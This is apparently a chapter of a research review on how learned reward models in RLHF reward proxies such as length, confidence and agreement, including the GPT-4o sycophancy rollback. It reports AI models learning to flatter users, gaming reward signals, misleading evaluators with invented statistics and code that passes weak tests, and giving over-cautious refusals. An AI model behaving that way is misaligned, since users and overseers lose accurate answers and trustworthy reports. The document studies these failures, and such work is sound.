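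Annotators may have a good reason to reject hedges. When Zhou and colleagues had nine language models answer exam questions, 32 per cent of the hedged answers were right, compared with 53 per cent of the emphatic ones. If the preference data followed a similar pattern, some of the hedged texts lost because they were wrong.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of stated confidence by attaching different confidence ratings to the same answer. One copy ended with a rating from 7 to 10 and the other with a rating from 0 to 3. Reward models consistently scored the confident copy higher, whether people had chosen or rejected the answer.

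They then trained two models, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The table shows results for Llama on two sets of questions. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy.

| Training | CommonsenseQA accuracy | Calibration error | TruthfulQA accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 71.8% | 20.8 | 41.1% | 46.1 |
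| Ordinary PPO | 76.4% | 17.3 | 46.5% | 42.5 |
| PPO, with some prompts asking for a confidence rating | 77.5% | 22.2 | 44.1% | 54.8 |
| The same prompts, recalibrated reward model | 77.1% | 12.1 | 47.0% | 39.9 |
| The same prompts, adjusted reward | 77.0% | 4.6 | 44.6% | 34.9 |

Leng and colleagues say that ordinary PPO made calibration worse, but Llama's calibration error fell in nine of their 12 comparisons, largely because accuracy rose. For a model that is overconfident at every level, average stated confidence equals accuracy plus calibration error. On TruthfulQA, this sum is about 87 per cent before PPO, 89 per cent after ordinary PPO, and 99 per cent after PPO in which a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a rating. Both PPO runs used the same reward model, but its preference for high ratings had little effect until the student gave ratings during training, as the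 covariance rule would predict. Mistral's confidence changed less.

The recalibrated reward model came from extra training in which a high rating wins if the answer was originally chosen and a low rating wins if it was rejected. The other repair leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward to

r + 2 × (r − recent average) × (confidence − 0.5)

where r is the score of the answer without its rating, and confidence runs from 0 to 1. An answer that scores one point above average gains 0.8 if the student was 90 per cent confident, and an answer one point below average loses 0.8. Neither repair uses an answer key. Both teach the student to be confident when people or the reward model would like the answer, and this matches the truth only as well as those preferences do.

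### How much people favour agreement

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined whether labellers preferred answers that agreed with the user, using 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which one was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a logistic model to predict the labeller's choice from these features. It predicted 71.3 per cent of unseen choices correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same dataset.

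With the other features held equal, no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, although truthfulness also helped. Such a match would therefore give an answer a win rate of at most about 56 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent that Bharadwaj and colleagues found. The two results do not conflict, because Bharadwaj and colleagues used no more than 100 pairs and their figure has a margin of error of about ten points either way.

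There are also reasons to expect a real difference. The Anthropic dataset's labellers chose answers as if they had written the requests themselves, while the later study's crowd workers read opinions made up by a language model and had to justify each choice in writing. People may enjoy being told they are right but find it tiresome when a chatbot tells a stranger the same thing.

The two studies also defined the trait differently. For the altered pairs, GPT-4o was instructed to validate the user's perspective and mirror the user's language without being "over the top", which mostly affects tone. The feature in the regression includes matching the user's stated preferences, such as giving a recipe without meat to a user who asks for one, which is a better answer.

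In October 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues used the same method on three datasets to measure how much answers agreed with the user's claims. Gemini 3 Flash graded each answer on a seven-step scale, from strongly challenging the claim to explicitly endorsing it.

| Dataset | Who chose | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | More agreeable, as a share of unequal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
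| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Crowd workers in the user's role | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of the website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

The averages combine kinds of claim with very different results. When the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, the more agreeable answer won more often than it lost in Chatbot Arena, by 23.4 percentage points. The margin was 3.4 points in the Anthropic data, and in Community Alignment the more agreeable answer lost slightly more often than it won. Chatbot Arena's voters judge replies to their own messages, so its larger margin fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that people are more lenient towards answers that agree with them. But the datasets also differ in their prompts, their answers and people's reasons for choosing between answers.

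Tone may explain part of the preference. *ELEPHANT* (2025) compares preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice from three datasets. The preferred answers offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

People can also choose a false answer because it persuades them. Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions, and compared answers that agreed with the user to answers that corrected the misconception. To make the agreeing answers convincing, they generated 4,096 for each misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored these answers above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing answer, but on the hardest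 misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45 per cent of the time.

Crowd workers also tended to prefer the explained correction, though less reliably on harder misconceptions. They did not hold the misconceptions themselves and could not look anything up, so their mistakes came more from difficulty telling good arguments from bad ones than from enjoying being agreed with.

A rubric can make a model judge favour agreement without anyone intending it. In the training runs of Bhattacharjee and colleagues, Claude Opus wrote the judge's instructions from a prompt that did not mention sycophancy. The rubric for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views", and the one for social harmony included an instruction to avoid corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers had picked these values because they were likely to favour agreement. Of 20 values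 chosen at random, some pushed towards agreement and others away from it. The judges in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* had no such rubric and were told only to pick the better response, so their preference for flattery must have come from somewhere else.

### Biases that persist in recent reward models

*One Bias After Another* tests four recent reward models and the older DeBERTa-v3. To test for length bias, the researchers took correct and incorrect solutions to grade-school mathematics problems and had Llama 3.1 8B pad the correct ones from about 170 words to 480. To test the effect of hedging, they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the right answer. To test for agreement with mistaken users, they extended the earlier MMLU test to four sets of questions.

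| Reward model | Picks the correct solution over a wrong one | Does so when the correct one is padded | Accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged | Sides with a mistaken user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 | 43% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 | 24% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 | 58% |
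| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 | 31% |

The older model could not tell correct mathematical solutions from incorrect ones and chose whichever was longer. The recent models prefer shorter ones, probably because their developers had curated the training data to counter a preference for long answers. The small model that padded the solutions may also have added mistakes or repetition, which a good reward model should penalise.

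Recent reward models still show the aversion to hedges that Zhou and colleagues found in DeBERTa-v3. A hedge lowers their accuracy more, though they were also more accurate to begin with. With few exceptions, they also scored a flat wrong answer higher than a hedged wrong answer. On an exam with many subjects, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged version higher only 2.4 per cent of the time. A model trained on such scores gets little reward for expressing doubt, even when it is wrong.

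A preference for brevity in mathematics doesn't carry over to conversation. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) collected 2025 votes from Chatbot Arena in which people had chosen the shorter, less formatted answer. Five reward models agreed with these votes only 20 to 51 per cent of the time. One, at 23 per cent, belongs to the same Skywork series that penalised padded mathematics. The test includes only votes against the usual style, so even a reward model that had learned people's average taste perfectly would do badly on it. Still, the same family of reward models may push a student towards shorter answers in mathematics and longer ones in conversation.

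The paper on recent reward models also reports two less familiar biases. When a question listed several options, accuracy depended on the position of the correct one. Scores also correlated weakly with how typical an answer was of a particular language model's writing. The correlation averaged about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some combinations of reward model and language model. A reward model with this second bias could favour the style of the model that wrote the chosen answers, which is the shortcut Curci and colleagues suspected in pairs labelled by model size.

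The researchers largely removed the length and hedging biases by finding the direction in the reward model's internal activity that corresponds to each trait and subtracting it. The average loss of accuracy from a hedge fell from 22.6 points to nearly zero. The same method reduced position bias in only some models. It failed for agreement, because making the reward model agree less with mistaken users also made it agree less with correct ones. AllenAI-Llama-8B, for example, sided with users 99.6 per cent of the time when they suggested the right answer, and it apparently uses some of the same internal signal when they are wrong.

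### Three origins of a proxy

A reward model's preference for a trait can come from people's taste, from the sample of answers they compared or from the way the reward model learned. The five traits in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* include a likely example of each.

Reward models probably score structured responses higher because people prefer them. When GPT-4o added a list and changed little else, people preferred the result about as often as the reward models scored it higher. If so, collecting more labels from the same people would confirm the preference. Whether structure still counts as a proxy depends on whether the trainers share that preference.

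The preference for jargon in the training pairs seems to come from a correlation in the sampled answers. The answer with jargon won slightly more often than it lost, yet people disliked jargon when GPT-4o added it to an existing answer. In ordinary answers, technical terms often accompany knowledge of the subject, so a labeller who wants expertise will pick more jargon without liking it. The length difference in Olmo 3's pairs would also come from a correlation, since the label there depends only on which model wrote the answer. Similarly, Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a reward model may learn to reward agreement in general from pairs in which the user was right.

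The reward models' own learning is the most likely explanation for the length and vagueness biases. People tended to prefer the shorter answers in the altered pairs, and the labels in the sample of training data showed about the same tendency, yet the reward models preferred the longer version 60 per cent of the time. They may have relied on length because it was easier to detect than quality, as Hermann and colleagues' networks relied on more available features, or they may have inherited the preference from the language models they started as. Shortening the answers may also have removed something useful that the crowd workers overlooked.

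The remedy for a fault depends on where it comes from. If it comes from the labellers' taste, new labellers or clearer instructions can change the preferences that the labels record. If it comes from a skewed sample, the data needs pairs in which the response with more of the trait is the worse one. If it comes from the reward model's learning, the labellers and existing labels can stay the same, but the model needs different training or a correction to its scores.

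### From audited answers to a trained student

Because an audit compares pairs of existing answers, it cannot show how a trait will change once a student model optimises the reward and moves beyond those answers. An audit that counts wins also ignores the size of the score gaps. This matters under strong optimisation, when a few flattering answers with very high scores can outweigh many narrow losses.

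The audited answers also cover a limited range. In the heading experiment of Geng and colleagues, an audit of the training pairs would have found that answers with three headings were preferred to answers with two, but it could not have revealed that the student would write 81 headings.

Whether optimisation makes a model more or less sycophantic can depend on the method. Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude model. The more answers it chose from, the less likely the selected one was to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, which also used this reward model, the model being trained became more likely to repeat such mistakes and to praise an argument when the user said they liked it. The two procedures started from different models and used different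 prompts, and either difference could explain the reversal. The model was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so some of the behaviour came from earlier training, which an audit of the reward model would not cover.

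## Training runs on language models and one withdrawn release

Researchers can see how a learned reward changes a language model by training the model to completion and comparing it with its starting version. They can count the words in its answers, check the answers against a key, or ask people which ones they believe.

### How much of the gain was length

Early users of reinforcement learning from human feedback noticed that their models' answers grew longer, and mostly attributed this to the training algorithm. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked how much of the improvement came from longer answers. They trained seven-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains people's choices between long answers to questions, and the Stack Exchange set uses upvotes on technical answers. For the third, RLCD, a language model was instructed to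 write a good reply and a bad one.

The researchers sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the trained student's scores with the starting model's inside each bin. If training had only made answers longer, the scores within a bin would not have changed. They also trained students on a reward that ignored the preference data completely:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

An answer of the target length earned 1, and an answer half that length earned 0.5. The targets were between 120 and 250 tokens. A panel of 12 simulated annotators, built on OpenAI's models, then compared each student's answers with the starting model's on 500 prompts.

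| Dataset | Tokens before | Tokens after ordinary training | Reward gain not due to length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack Exchange | 203 | 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

With 500 prompts, sampling error is about two percentage points, so the two rewards did equally well. The 2 per cent figure for WebGPT is less certain than it looks because few bins contained answers from both models. The figure was 15 per cent with a stronger drift penalty, which kept the two models' answers closer in length.

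Another comparison suggests that the simulated annotators did not simply like long answers. The longest of eight WebGPT answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48 per cent of the time. The student trained on length with the drift penalty averaged 118 tokens and won 56 per cent, while one trained without the penalty wrote 167 tokens and won 53 per cent. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the student had to lengthen its answers by describing more. If so, rewarding a proxy improved something the trainers wanted because the two varied together, which is also how a reward for quality can increase flattery.

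The preference data only slightly favoured longer answers, but length became the main direction of training. Always picking the longer answer would have matched the WebGPT labels 55.7 per cent of the time, yet the WebGPT reward model's scores for eight answers to the same prompt had an average correlation of 0.72 with length. The reward models' confidence remained low on most training pairs, and their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favoured the longer answer.

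### Better scores without longer answers

Training with recent reward models still makes answers longer, but Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, show that a student can improve without this growth. They trained two Qwen3 models, with reasoning mode switched off, on prompts from Chatbot Arena. The reward model came from the Skywork series, and audits had found that some models in that series favoured long answers in conversation. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO): the student wrote eight answers to each prompt, and training raised the probability of those that scored above the group's average.

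In a second version, Li and colleagues multiplied each reward by

1 / (1 + α × answer's length / group's average length)

They then tested the students on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, two sets of chat prompts where a language model compares each answer with a reference answer.

| Model | Arena-Hard score | Tokens | AlpacaEval score, corrected for length | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
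| Ordinary training | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Rescaled reward | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Ordinary training | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Rescaled reward | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

The larger student gained 13.4 points on Arena-Hard with the ordinary reward, while its answers doubled in length. With the rescaled reward, it gained 15.6 points and its answers grew by only seven tokens. The student therefore learned something from the reward model besides writing longer answers. Length may still have contributed to the score under the ordinary reward, since the two versions of the student may have earned similar scores in different ways.

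The smaller student's results suggest that length contributed a good deal. After ordinary training, it gained 19.2 points on Arena-Hard, where Li and colleagues did not correct for length, but lost 6.2 points on AlpacaEval, where they did. The benchmarks also use different prompts, so the gap between these results does not isolate the effect of length.

The correction that produced these results was very small. In chat training α was 0.00133, so an answer twice the average length lost only about 0.13 per cent of its reward compared with an average one. The correction could still matter because the reward was a logistic function of the answer's lead over a reference answer, which flattens as it approaches 1. The two formulas imply that extra text as long as an average answer must raise the reward model's score by roughly α / (1 − reward) to offset the correction. That is 0.003 points when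 the reward is 0.5, but 0.13 at 0.99 and 1.3 at 0.999. The correction therefore strongly discourages padding only once the student comfortably beats the reference. This calculation is not in the paper, but it fits what happened in training, where answers first grew and later shrank.

*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) reports that correcting AlpacaEval for length raised its agreement with the human votes on Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. But the correction doesn't remove other proxies, such as headings or a confident tone, which may raise scores from both the judge and the reward model. The 92.8 shows that the judge preferred the student's answers, not that they were more accurate.

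When a model is trained on mathematics problems and rewarded for correct final answers, a judge's taste doesn't affect the reward. Li and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, a reasoning model with seven billion parameters, on such problems. After ordinary training, its accuracy on the MATH500 test was still 92.1 per cent, but its solutions had grown from 3,994 to 5,006 tokens. With the rescaled reward, it reached 94.0 per cent in 1,764 tokens. So answers can lengthen even when nobody's preferences favour length, and in this case the extra text was unnecessary. On the harder 2024 AIME, however, ordinary training raised accuracy and shortened the solutions.

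### Wrong answers that people accept

When a model's wrong answers become more convincing, the change is harder to notice than an increase in length. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this change in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using tasks with known answers so that they could compare what people approved with what was correct.

In the reading task, QuALITY, the student model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but it averaged about 5,000 tokens, which takes most people about 15 minutes to read. In the programming task, APPS, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and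 they could write and run their own tests.

Wen and colleagues trained language models on three rewards, only one of which was learned from comparisons. That one came from a reward model trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. The second came from a model trained on people's ratings of single arguments. The third, for programming, went to programs that passed the two easiest official tests, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators usually wrote only two or three simple tests.

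| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, ratings of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. If we treat it as constant, we can estimate which answers gained approvals from the increases in approval and evaluator error. In programming, both rose by about 14 points, so practically all the extra approvals went to wrong programs. In the reading task with rated arguments, evaluators accepted about 11 more wrong answers and 5 fewer right ones out of every 100, so they had become worse at recognising correct answers as well as easier to persuade.

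The evaluators seemed to try at least as hard with the trained model as with the starting one. They used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Their comments show that the starting model sometimes argued for one answer and then for the other, while the trained model stuck to its choice and supported it with invented statistics. The trained model's programs were harder to read and more often passed the evaluators' own tests. One of its wrong programs passed all of those tests but only 26.8 per cent of the official ones. The starting model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 per cent of the official tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

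As a control, the researchers trained students against the correct answers or, in programming, against all the official tests. These students became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people much less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the persuasion, rather than reinforcement learning in general. The reading half of the control is weaker evidence, because the reward depended only on the chosen answer and did nothing to improve the arguments. Evaluators often said they were unsure, which the researchers counted as disapproval.

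The original results are now in serious doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and concluded that much of the findings may be due to major bugs that made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. They fixed the problems in one experiment, reran it and found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that training on human approval can reward misleading answers.

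For the reading task, the original paper's appendix lists the question and answer options as the student's input, but not the passage. It also omits the passage from the inputs to the reward model trained on rated arguments. Without the passage, a student could not look up evidence, and the reward model could not distinguish real quotations from invented ones. However, the paper also describes students quoting the passage, so the appendix may be incomplete.

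The measurements still show that these students misled people more often after training. But the measurements are poor evidence that a correctly built training run would have the same effect, and the one corrected rerun suggests it might not.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after reinforcement learning from human feedback, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80 per cent of a model's responses, an increase of 48 per cent. On the Marketplace benchmark, the model also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, vague wording and paltering (misleading people with true statements). These measures concern the model's language, not whether anyone came to believe something false, so they support only part of Wen and colleagues' claim.

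### When more optimisation makes answers worse

Beyond some point, further optimisation can undo earlier gains. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a reward model with six billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels, then optimised answers against the smaller models while tracking the gold model's score.

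The learned score kept climbing, but the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two formulas fit the gold score's gain:

best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants that depend on the reward model and its data, and β is unrelated to the drift penalty. The α term describes the initial gain from optimisation, and the β term describes how quickly the gain gives way to loss. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. Best-of-n selection would then give these results:

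| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

In this example, sampling 60,000 answers instead of 16 takes far more computation and makes the result worse. With best-of-n sampling, the gain disappears at four times the KL divergence of the peak, compared with about 7.4 times under the formula for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from runs with up to 1,000 answers and then confirmed it with up to 60,000, so its fit over the longer range was a prediction.

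The fall in the true score is evidence about the reward model's errors. If the learned score were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a higher learned score would still raise the true score. If the true score and the noise had equal variance, half of every gain in the learned score would be real. A decline requires a different kind of error, such as occasional very large errors or a preference for traits that make answers worse in large amounts.

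Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed or softened the decline, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Training a reward model on four times as many pairs helped, but repeating the same pairs four times did not. A larger student gained less from optimisation because it started better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The drift penalty did not raise the gold score at any given divergence and worked like stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

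The gold model was itself trained on human comparisons, so if people like flattery, the score it gives could keep rising as the student becomes more sycophantic.

The decline also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same curve in DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's preferences as a proxy for the true score. The formula for reinforcement learning fit these results with half the error of a quadratic one. Smaller students, and students allowed to drift less during training, extrapolated length more strongly, which is consistent with networks' tendency to learn easy features first. Correcting the training objective for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

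### How much optimisation the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive how far a developer can usefully go with a given number of comparisons. In their theory, every possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true score with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all answers is relevant to any one prompt. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the gain over the starting model is at most

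σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The second limit comes from the number of relevant answers in the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The student can do no better than the best of these, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. If p is 0.01, a thousand comparisons allow a gain of at most 2.5σ, and a hundred thousand allow 3.9σ. In the second case, a KL budget above about 7.6 cannot raise the limit, and with a real reward model it risks a decline.

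To test the shape of this limit, Aouad and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They trained small reward models on these labels, used each to select the best of up to 8,192 answers to new prompts, and recorded the highest gold score it reached. For the smallest reward model, the square root of log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in that peak, log M explained 99.0 per cent, and M itself explained only 57 per cent. The test hardly separates the first two, though the square root fitted better for larger reward models. The pattern held even with a third of the labels reversed at random.

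The theory assumes that comparing two answers teaches the student nothing about a third, so the student cannot extrapolate and can only choose among answers that somebody compared. The reward models in the experiment had to generalise, because the test prompts were new, and the peak still grew at the predicted rate. But the experiment used the gold score to locate each peak, and a developer working with human preferences has no such score. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested their rule with people's choices or by training a student.

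### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into this difficulty with an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that the model was behaving badly. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company published accounts of the episode on 29 April and 2 May.

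OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI's published principles for its models explicitly discourage sycophancy, so the company had not changed its aim.

OpenAI trains such updates by reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once, and the weight on each signal affects the result. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included changes to the use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers.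 Its earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the fault to relying too much on short-term feedback.

Several changes could each pass on their own but fail in combination. Suppose flattering answers trail honest ones by 0.25 points of total reward, and each of three changes narrows the gap by 0.1. With any one change, flattery still trails by 0.15 and training suppresses it. With all three, it leads by 0.05, and strong optimisation can make flattery common even when its lead is small. OpenAI has not published the scores that would show whether this happened.

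OpenAI's checks missed the problem. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were not looking for sycophancy specifically, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favourable numbers and released the model.

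Another weakness of the user trial was that it partly repeated the signal that the update had added to training, since its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and users' choices between pairs of answers. If people reward agreeable answers with a thumbs-up, a more sycophantic model will look better in both training and the trial. Gao and colleagues could see the decline in their experiments only because they had a second score that the student was not optimising. OpenAI's closest equivalent was its expert testers' impressions, which the company later said it should have given more weight.

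The update as a whole very probably caused the behaviour, since the behaviour arrived with it and OpenAI responded by withdrawing the update. The case also shows that users can approve of a model even when its developer considers its behaviour a serious fault. It does not show which part of the update was responsible, because OpenAI withdrew all the changes at once, published no measurements of sycophancy before and after, and did not report training the same model without the feedback signal. A thumbs-up rates a single answer, so the case is not direct evidence about training on comparisons between answers. To find out whether user feedback set the direction, OpenAI would have to train several copies of the model with the new signal and several without it, keep everything else the same, and measure how often each copy endorses a user's mistake.

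## Attempts to correct one proxy at a time

Correcting one trait in a controlled experiment can show more about causes than OpenAI's withdrawal of its whole GPT-4o update. Researchers change how the reward treats that trait, keep the starting model, prompts and training method the same, and compare the resulting students. If a reward for length was leading the student away from the intended quality, removing it should produce a better student. If the student gets worse or another unwanted trait grows, something besides length was also affecting the student's direction.

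Lamparth and colleagues call one of these failures reward bias substitution. The correction works on the trait it targets, but the student then earns its reward through a different trait that also raises the score.

### A length penalty that cost accuracy

To look for substitution, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on prompts from UltraFeedback. The reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, and they subtracted a length penalty from its score:

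reward = score − λ × tokens / 100

With λ at 4, a hundred extra tokens lowered an answer's score by four points. The researchers did four training runs at each of three strengths, then tested the students on MMLU, which is multiple choice, and on TriviaQA, where the model writes its own answer and the probability that it is right.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
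| Average answer length, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |
| Right answers abandoned when the user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

Without the penalty, accuracy and stated confidence stayed near their starting levels, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause the damage. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty worked.

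The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points, because accuracy fell by 15 points and confidence rose by four. Lamparth and colleagues explain the rise in confidence by noting that hedges lengthen answers and that reward models tend to score hedged answers lower, so a student that drops its hedges both shortens its answers and raises its score. They did not test whether the reward model favoured the more confident of the student's own answers, and they did not count refusals. The drop in accuracy is therefore better established than its cause.

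The size of the penalty also matters. Ordinary training had lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, perhaps because it cut every answer off at 256. The weaker penalty returned the average length to about its starting level, and the losses at that strength were small enough to be due to chance. The stronger penalty pushed answers well below their original length and did clear damage, though the four runs differed a good deal, with a 95 per cent interval for TriviaQA accuracy of 29 to 52 per cent. The experiment shows that a heavy length penalty can make a student worse, but not that merely undoing the growth in length would.

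Lamparth and colleagues cite other reports of the same kind of shift. In some experiments, image classifiers trained to ignore one misleading cue came to rely more on another. When Miao and colleagues tested a fixed length penalty on three language models, the students' win rates still fell late in training. The remaining fault was over-cautious refusals, although Miao and colleagues showed this only through examples.

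### Shorter answers that take the user's side

Agreement with the user could also increase when answers get shorter. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies from eight models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Other Reddit users had judged all of these posters to be at fault. A model judge had labelled whether each reply endorsed the poster's behaviour. After adjusting for differences between models and between posts, replies that endorsed the behaviour were on average 124.5 characters shorter than those that did not (95 per cent interval 109 to 140).

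At roughly four characters per token, that difference is about 31 tokens. With λ at 8, an endorsing reply would score about 2.5 points higher after the penalty than a critical reply that the reward model scored equally. A length penalty can therefore unintentionally reward agreement.

The link depends on how one measures agreement. When the researchers used each model's separate verdict on who was at fault, they found no reliable association with the length of its open reply. They also found no clear change in sycophancy in the training experiment. However, they tested only whether the model gave up a right answer when the user objected, which the starting model already did 65 per cent of the time, and not whether it excused bad behaviour.

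### Why a fixed set of answers cannot settle the matter

Developers usually check a correction by scoring a fixed set of answers before and after it. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such check can reliably show whether the correction removed a bias or just moved it. Their argument uses an example in which three numbers represent each answer's length, confidence and quality.

1. The true reward is quality alone. The reward model adds all three numbers together.
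2. The correction subtracts length, which leaves confidence plus quality.
3. In the fixed set, the three traits are unrelated to one another. The researchers know every answer's true quality, as well as its score before and after the correction.
4. Four students now train on the corrected reward. Their starting models differ only in which traits tend to accompany length in the answers they write.
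5. While length earned reward, it raised or lowered the traits that went with it. Removing it reverses that effect. For traits that follow a bell curve, each trait's average changes by minus its covariance with length, divided by β, the weight on the drift penalty.

The table gives the changes in standard deviations, with β = 1. In the published example, length and confidence rise together. The table reverses this relationship so that confidence rises after the correction, as it did in the GRPO experiment.

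| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Bias removed |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better student, but also surer |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Bias moved |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The fixed set, the reward model and the correction are the same in all four rows, so any score computed from them is also the same. Having the true reward for the answers in the set does not help, because it does not measure the quality of the different answers each student will write after training.

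The theorem shows that such a check can fail, but not how often. If the fixed set consists of the starting model's own answers and β is known, a developer can partly address this by giving more weight to the answers that training would make more likely, which gives an estimate of the outcome before training. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting model hardly ever gives, which is also when extrapolation would be most extreme.

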